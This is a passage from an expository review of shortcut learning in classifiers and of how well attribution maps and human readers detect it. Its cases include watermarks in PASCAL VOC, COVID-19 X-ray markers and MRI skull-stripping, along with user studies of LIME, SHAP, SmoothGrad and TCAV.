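A well-known case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs for recognising 20 kinds of object. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two models on it. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics of small image patches and applies a linear rule to them. The other was a deep neural network already trained on the much larger ImageNet collection.

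On a picture of a horse and rider, heat maps computed with layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for the network, but a copyright tag in the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the photographs were downloaded automatically from Flickr, and neither the organisers nor the competitors noticed the tags for many years. The likely common cause of the horses and the tags is a photographer who specialises in horses and stamps the pictures.

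Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the images. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse. These edits confirm that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, but they are individual examples and don't measure how many of its correct answers depended on the tag.

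The overall score for horses did not indicate a problem. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures of a class above all others, was 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network. Comparing other animals could have raised suspicion, because the classifier trailed the network by 13 to 35 percentage points on birds, cats, cows, dogs and sheep. The tag can't fully explain the near-tie on horses, since most horse pictures had no tag. Many showed riding competitions, and the classifier also used the hurdles.

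The heat map alone would not have been enough evidence of a shortcut. Clark and colleagues found in their watermark experiment that watermarks received extra importance whether or not they were informative, and they ask researchers to re-examine earlier successes, including this one. The edits resolve that concern for the Fisher vector classifier. The neural network provides some further evidence that salience isn't the whole explanation, because removing the same conspicuous tag left its heat map unchanged too. The comparison isn't clean, though, because Lapuschkin and colleagues used different propagation rules for the two models.

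Later papers repeated the observation with other models. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) trained another neural network on PASCAL VOC and computed a range of explanations for each prediction. The watermark received high relevance even at the 5th percentile of that range, which the paper treats as confirmation of the shortcut. This result is unlikely to be a random fluctuation, but a method that systematically favours conspicuous marks would also produce it. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) trained a detector to treat horses as anomalies, and its maps highlighted watermarks, bars and fences. Agreement between the methods is weak evidence of a shortcut because they could all favour conspicuous marks.

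### A shortcut that inspection missed

The neural network in the horse study also had a shortcut, which Lapuschkin and colleagues missed when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye. The heat maps had made the network look like the sound model of the two. On pictures of aeroplanes, they generally concentrated on the aircraft, while those of the Fisher vector classifier also highlighted the sky.

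Researchers found one shortcut with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups the heat maps of a whole class by similarity, so that a person can examine a few groups instead of thousands of maps. One group of aeroplane maps highlighted the borders of the image. The network accepted only square inputs, so the software had filled out oblong photographs by repeating their edge pixels. Around an aeroplane this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to use them. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed that the network relied on them.

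The attributions here contained evidence of the shortcut, but a reader who looked at a few typical maps would have concluded that the network recognised aircraft. A person must still decide which of SpRAy's groups are suspicious, and SpRAy can only group what the attribution method has highlighted.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of them had taken the positive and negative X-rays from different sources, so any consistent difference between the sources, such as the lettering on the X-rays, predicted the diagnosis perfectly in the training data.

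*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) rebuilt and audited models that detect COVID-19 in radiographs. The first dataset combined 112,120 negative films from a single American hospital with 408 positive ones, collected mostly from figures in scientific publications and from websites. The second, meant as a fairer test, contained 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive films, all from one region of Spain but from different hospitals and periods.

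In both cases, the models had an AUROC above 0.99 on new films from the dataset used for training, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other dataset, losing roughly half of their advantage over guessing. DeGrave and colleagues tested two other explanations for the fall. Simpler models did no better on outside films, and the fall persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it.

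These tests suggested that the models used shortcuts but did not identify them. To find possible shortcuts, the researchers used Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many reference images. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the markers labelling the left or right side of the body, arrows, the corners of the image, the diaphragm or the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues cite guarantees that such methods highlight important pixels and no others. The later theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues limits the value of those guarantees because it applies to complete and linear methods, including Expected Gradients.

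They therefore edited films directly. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative film, and moved the shoulders of a negative film to the upper corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive films. The table gives the models' outputs as log odds and as probabilities.

| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability of COVID-19 before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
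| Positive film, marker from the negative film | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.7% |
| Negative film, marker from the positive film | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.0001% | 50% |
| Negative film, shoulders moved | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.001% | 0.8% |

As a control, they made 1,000 random exchanges of patches of the same size. None lowered the output for the positive film as much as exchanging the marker did, and only four raised the output for the negative film more. The marker clearly affected these predictions, but the positive film remained positive without its original marker, so that prediction also depended on other evidence. The shoulder edit also had a larger effect than nearly all the random exchanges, but left the film clearly negative.

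DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative networks to make negative films look positive and vice versa. The networks altered the lungs, markers and borders, and the classifiers usually assigned the altered films to the opposite class. Because all the changes occurred together, the result doesn't show how much each one contributed. The marker exchange is more informative because it changes only the markers.

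The maps alone could not have established whether there was a shortcut. A reader who saw only the maps that highlighted lungs would have been reassured, and a highlighted marker could have been a false alarm. The external test revealed a problem, the maps suggested possible shortcuts, and the edits confirmed two of them.

An external test can also miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in films from either dataset. If these properties are associated with COVID-19 in both datasets, a model that uses them will keep its accuracy. They plausibly conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of disease, but they did not measure how much of the remaining external performance depended on these shared shortcuts.

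### Brain outlines and Alzheimer's disease

A more recent case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model relies on a shortcut. Software for analysing brain scans often first removes the skull and other surrounding tissue, a step called skull-stripping. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* that networks then use the resulting brain outline as a shortcut.

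They trained the same type of network on eight versions of 1,980 scans, half from patients with Alzheimer's disease and half from healthy people of similar age and sex. Accuracy was 71.1% with the skull left in and 81.6% after skull-stripping. In some versions they reduced the scans to black and white, which removes the texture of the tissue but keeps its shape. Networks trained on the skull-stripped, black-and-white scans still reached accuracies between 78.1% and 81.6%.

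The heat maps were consistent with this result. Maps for the stripped black-and-white scans correlated at 0.51 to 0.58 with those for the stripped originals, compared with 0.08 to 0.23 for versions that included the skull. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks consistently used shapes, particularly the outlines introduced by skull-stripping, and made little use of texture.

The accuracies show that shape alone can predict the label about as well as the full image. Because each version of the images had its own network, the accuracies do not show whether the network trained on full images uses shape. Two correlated cues can support equally accurate models, as the thermometer example showed. A direct test would change the outline of a stripped scan, leave the interior unchanged, and run the network trained on full images on the result.

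It's also unclear whether the outline is spurious. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and Tinauer and colleagues chose the thresholds for their black-and-white scans to preserve the pattern of shrinkage. If the network responds to a smaller brain, it may be using a real sign of the disease, but if it responds to errors in where the software cut, it is using a shortcut. The maps can't distinguish these explanations because both would put credit along the edge.

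### When the map falls in the right place

Researchers also publish heat maps as evidence that a model has no shortcut. *Interpretable Prostate Cancer Detection using a Small Cohort of MRI Images* (2026) shows maps for 16 correctly classified scans, the eight cancer cases and eight normal cases on which the model was most confident. In the cancer cases, the maps mainly highlight the central prostate and pelvis, which the paper presents as evidence that the model learned clinical features instead of artefacts. But showing only confident, correct cases leaves out the errors in which a shortcut would be easiest to notice.

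*X-Beat* (2026) similarly concludes that a model that classifies images of heart recordings does not base its decisions on layout, because its attribution maps highlight the traces and not the grid or margins. These maps had almost no correlation with maps from a randomised network, so they depended on what the trained network had learned, but that could include a shortcut. A further test found that the model relied only "somewhat more" on the centre of the image than on the periphery, which is a weaker finding than the paper's conclusion.

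In an earlier study, *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux isolated the lungs in each X-ray and then classified the result. Their heat maps matched areas that radiologists considered important, but they still found signs of dataset bias when they compared performance on internal and external data. A cue inside the lungs isn't necessarily medical, since differences in exposure or image processing also affect that region.

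A much larger study measured how often a saliency map that looks right accompanies a wrong answer. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from one American hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They tested both models there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per model. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models reported were false positives.

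Each map's concentration score was the share of importance inside the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest occupied, so 1 means no concentration. With Grad-CAM, which builds a map from a network's late internal features, the convolutional network's median score was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and false findings. The probability that a correct finding had a more concentrated map than a false one (0.5 is no better than guessing) was 0.48 at the NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi.

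The model's confidence predicted whether a finding was correct better than the concentration of its maps did. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's reported findings were false. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50.3%. Adding the maps to a confidence-based error detector calibrated at the NIH made the detector worse in Hanoi, because the relation between concentration and correctness had the opposite sign there. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of this reversal to the different mix of findings at each site.

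Before Grad-CAM removes negative values, the full map for this convolutional network adds up to a multiple of the class score minus a constant, so the map distributes the score over the image. A confident false positive needs strong evidence for the disease, and that evidence can lie in the chest, as it does for a true positive.

The study does not identify a shortcut, and many of the errors may have other causes. Its measure would also treat attribution to a chest tube as plausible, because the tube lies inside the chest. But readers make the same judgement when they see a heatmap highlight the right organ, so the results count against using such a highlight to rule out errors or shortcuts.

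### What published cases leave out

One successful edit can show that a model used a shortcut on the edited image. But published successes are weak evidence of how often attributions find shortcuts, because researchers are more likely to publish a striking discovery than an attribution map that didn't lead to one.

Suppose 100 models are trained on images with a visible mark, and 20 of them rely on it. An attribution method highlights the mark for 15 of those 20 and for 60 of the other 80. That is 75% of each group, so the highlighting provides no information about whether a model relies on the mark. Researchers edit out the mark whenever the method highlights it, and publish only if the model's output changes. The literature then contains the 15 confirmed discoveries but none of the 60 false alarms, and nobody investigates the five models that rely on the mark but for which the method didn't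 highlight it.

Clark and colleagues' results make the false alarms in this example realistic. Published cases also tend to involve shortcuts that people can see and name, such as a tag, which makes a memorable picture. A slight difference in contrast across the whole film has no location for a map to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found such differences in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, by using networks that each detect one property, such as contrast or sharpness. If a detector could separate positive films from negative ones, the property was a possible shortcut. Three collections curated by medical professionals showed no such differences in contrast or sharpness. This method finds possible shortcuts in the data without a heat map, but only a test of the diagnostic model can show whether it uses them.

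To estimate how often attributions miss shortcuts, researchers would have to choose models without looking at their attribution maps, test all of them with the same edits, and only then compare the maps with the results. The estimate would still cover only the shortcuts someone had thought to edit.

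## Experiments with people who read the explanations

Researchers who suspect a shortcut can edit the image and run the model again, but most readers have only the explanation. A misleading score does harm when these readers draw wrong conclusions from it. Experimenters measure readers' conclusions by asking participants which cue a model uses, what it will predict next, or whether they would deploy it.

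### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known positive result comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs hand-picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise.

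The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned the snow or the background.

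| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but Ribeiro and colleagues chose the examples to show the flaw. Snow was a perfect cue in the training photographs and accounted for both errors in the test photographs. No control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change. The study also didn't include a classifier that didn't rely on snow, so it can't show whether an explanation that highlighted snow would have made the students distrust such a model.

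Many people can find a shortcut without attributions. In *Two4Two* (2021), 30 participants examined simulated images for patterns that a model might use. Given only a simple explanation based on example images, 43% found a planted colour bias and 47% a rotation bias. These rates are close to the 44% of students who named snow before seeing LIME's explanations. Most participants also correctly rejected two irrelevant patterns, so they weren't just agreeing with every suggestion.

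*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) used the husky and wolf task again, with a comparison group that saw no explanations. Participants studied a few examples and then predicted the classifier's answers on new photographs. Those who saw maps from Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or Occlusion (which covers parts of an image and measures the change in output) predicted significantly better than the comparison group. This is stronger evidence that attributions can help people understand this kind of flaw than the original experiment provided.

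*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis that describes these experiments, reports that 242 people took part in the husky task. In a control condition, participants saw maps of visually conspicuous areas, computed without reference to the classifier, and their predictions were worse than with no explanation. None of the attribution methods improved predictions on misclassified photographs from ImageNet, however, so success with snow in the husky task does not carry over to a model's errors in general.

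### Words that readers can recognise as irrelevant

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested explanations of text classifiers with crowd workers who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. One classifier had learned to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism partly by using headers and authors' names. The researchers removed many such features from the training data for a second classifier. The first classifier was more accurate on newsgroup posts (94.0% versus 88.6%) but less accurate on religious and atheist websites (57.3% versus 69.0%).

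Workers saw explanations of both classifiers side by side and chose the one they expected to do better in the real world. They usually chose correctly, picking the second classifier even though the original was more accurate on newsgroup posts. In a further experiment, workers marked words for removal from the original classifier, and retraining without those words improved its accuracy on the websites.

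These results are useful because the workers had to recognise irrelevant words for themselves. But neither experiment included people who saw the texts without explanations, so it is uncertain how much the explanations helped. People can also easily see that an author's name is poor evidence about religion, whereas an irrelevant pattern of pixels may have no obvious meaning.

### Birds on sky and dogs in a bamboo forest

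In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested both attribution maps and the people who read them. To test the maps, they placed all the birds on a sky background and all the dogs in a bamboo forest, then trained a network to separate birds from dogs. The network correctly classified 97% of test images that showed only sky or bamboo, which confirms that it had learned to use the backgrounds.

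They measured the structural similarity between maps from 15 attribution methods and two versions of the known answer. The first version gave equal importance to the whole background and none to the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, but SmoothGrad Squared and VarGrad, two variants of SmoothGrad, scored only 0.06 and 0.08. The second version weighted the background by each method's own map of the same background without an animal. All the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against this version, and VarGrad scored highest.

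The second comparison is too generous a test of correctness because each method is scored against an answer it helped define. A method that repeatedly highlights the same small part of the background can score well even if the network uses the rest of the background. Most of the scores against the first version still support the conclusion that the maps reflected the shortcut. But the comparison did not include a normal network on the same images, so it could not reveal the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues later found with hospital tags.

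The experiment with people used a different network, which sorted dogs into ten breeds. The flawed version was trained on photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as snow for Great Pyrenees and blue sky for Chihuahuas. The 54 participants, most of whom had experience with machine learning, acted as quality testers for a company that sells such models. They saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready for customers. The table gives the average ratings.

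| Maps shown | Normal model | Model trained with breed-specific backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

The median ratings for the flawed model were 2, 2 and 3, and some participants still recommended it. Participants rejected other defective models more firmly, including one trained on random labels and one whose final layer the researchers had reset, mainly because those models' predictions were visibly wrong. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people relied on predictions and failed to identify defective models from attributions.

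That conclusion is too broad for the background shortcut. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, participants rated the flawed model at least 1.5 points lower, and most said that its maps did not highlight what they had expected. Only the Integrated Gradients maps did not lower the ratings. The test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training photographs, so the predictions probably gave participants little evidence of the flaw.

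The experiment can't show that the maps caused the lower ratings, because every participant saw maps. Participants could also have noticed the blue sky behind every Chihuahua from the photographs alone. The researchers add that participants may have relied on predictions because dog breeds are familiar, and might behave differently in a less familiar field.

### Telling participants about possible shortcuts

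In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues added a control group and tested the effect of a warning. They told some of their 200 participants about possible spurious signals but not the others. Participants again rated dog-breed models for deployment on a scale of 1 to 5. Some saw SmoothGrad maps and others only predictions. The remaining groups saw influential training images or scores from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class responds to a concept chosen by the user, such as a hospital tag.

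| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Shortcut model, uninformed | Shortcut model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues found that uninformed participants did not conclusively reject the shortcut model with any explanation, and that informed participants conclusively rejected it only with TCAV. The warning did not change the median ratings for SmoothGrad. Participants shown SmoothGrad rated the shortcut model significantly differently from the control group only when they were uninformed.

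SmoothGrad may still have been of some use, despite the median of 3. Uninformed participants who saw its maps rated the shortcut model one point lower than the control group did, which is a sign of doubt, though not of rejection. With TCAV, the warning lowered the ratings of the normal and shortcut models equally, so they stayed one point apart. Part of TCAV's apparent success may therefore reflect greater suspicion of every model. Medians on a five-point scale can hide smaller effects.

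### A placebo for feature scores

Participants may also respond to a chart of scores merely because it looks informative. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) controlled for this with a placebo, a chart of random importance scores. In the study, 796 crowd workers compared models that predicted Airbnb listing prices. In each of ten comparisons, participants saw two models' predictions and errors for a listing, along with bar charts of feature importance, and chose the model they expected to be more accurate on new listings.

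One model in each pair had trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The researchers tested both on New York listings, where relations learned in Los Angeles might not hold. The ridge and lasso charts showed the models' own weights. The "dense" version used 19 numerical inputs, and the "sparse" version added eight more, most of them categorical. The gaps in the table are the differences in test accuracy between the two models.

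| Chart shown | Correct choices, dense | Model gap, dense | Correct choices, sparse | Model gap, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 49.5% | not reported | 60.2% | not reported |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 0.01 | 46.7% | 0.14 |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 0.01 | 54.3% | 0.15 |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 0.20 | 69.5% | 0.36 |

Overall, participants chose correctly 61.6% of the time with SHAP and 54.8% with random scores, which served as a placebo. Participants given the placebo did well on the sparse data. Dinu and colleagues suggest that they may have chosen whichever model had the smaller error on the listing shown, a rule that gives the correct answer for six of the ten sparse examples. The placebo is necessary because without it, SHAP's 69.5% would look like an advantage of almost 20 points over guessing.

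The unequal gaps between the models make it hard to compare the explanation methods. On the dense data, participants with ridge and lasso charts had to pick the better of two almost equally accurate models. SHAP did best where the models differed most, so its advantage over ridge and lasso there may be partly because the models were easier to tell apart.

The instructions also misleadingly described a positive weight as a positive correlation between the feature and the price. A SHAP score describes how a feature's value in one listing affects that listing's predicted price. If extra bedrooms raise the predicted price, a listing with few bedrooms gets a negative score even though bedrooms and price are positively correlated. The study tested novices who were given these instructions, so it gives limited evidence about readers who understand what the scores mean.

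### Partly wrong maps

Other researchers vary the accuracy of the explanation itself. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 participants simulated time series that an AI supposedly sorted into two classes. The explanations highlighted 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the region that determined the class. Participants completed 20 trials with feedback, then predicted the AI's decisions in 20 trials without feedback. Everyday knowledge and visual intuition could not help them with the task.

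Predictions were less accurate at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even at 100%, where the highlights were perfectly placed, only some participants predicted well above chance. The lower levels reduced the number of participants who learned to predict accurately, rather than lowering everyone's accuracy equally.

Some participants predicted the decisions well but described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the AI used. This could easily happen with correlated inputs if readers learn to rely on a proxy. In the earlier example with two inputs that agree 90% of the time, someone who watches only the unused x₂ would still predict the model's output correctly in 90% of cases. Accurate prediction is therefore only partial evidence that a reader knows which input the model uses. Participants' own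 ratings were also of little help, because they correlated with prediction accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct.

The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether an incorrect map is better or worse than none. The AI was also simulated, but this let the researchers control exactly how much of each explanation was correct, which is an advantage over studies of real models.

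### Reading scores as advice or causes

Readers can also draw a false conclusion from a score that describes the model correctly. In interviews reported in *Explanation Navigator* (2026), four participants treated the sign and size of a feature's score as evidence of which way to change that feature. The score does not contain this information. If a health model rates a mid-range blood pressure highest, a low reading and a high reading can both get negative scores, although the low one has to rise and the high one has to fall to improve the rating.

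The interviews identify a way of misreading scores but don't establish how common it is. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) gives some indication. It examined business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and classified 42.5% of them as making problematic interpretations. Some of the papers treated scores as evidence about what influences real-world outcomes, and recommended strategies to managers or policymakers on that basis.

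One claim of this kind was that variables with positive average SHAP values have positive effects on the outcome. But for a linear model, an input's marginal scores average zero over the reference data, whatever the sign of its weight. The count supports Haufe and colleagues' concern that people read attributions as statements about the data or its causes. It measures what authors wrote and has no comparison group, so it can't show whether they would have made similar claims from ordinary regression coefficients.

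### Whether prior knowledge explains the different results

Attributions helped most when they pointed to something visible that readers could tell was irrelevant, such as snow or an author's name. General knowledge of the subject seems to matter more here than prior knowledge of the particular shortcut, because it lets a reader see that snow is not part of a wolf. Ribeiro and colleagues' procedure included no warning about snow, and in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues a warning did not make SmoothGrad more effective. In the time-series experiment, where general knowledge was no help, many participants learned little even from correct highlights.

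Participants in the experiments also answered different questions. A reader can name snow just by noticing it, but must judge that a cue will fail in use before rejecting a model. A participant could notice the backgrounds in the dog photographs and still recommend the model, expecting customers' photographs to look similar. The husky experiment made that judgement easier by including two errors that snow explained. Researchers could test how much such errors matter by adding them for some participants in the 2022 design and asking everyone to name the suspected cue as well as rate the model.
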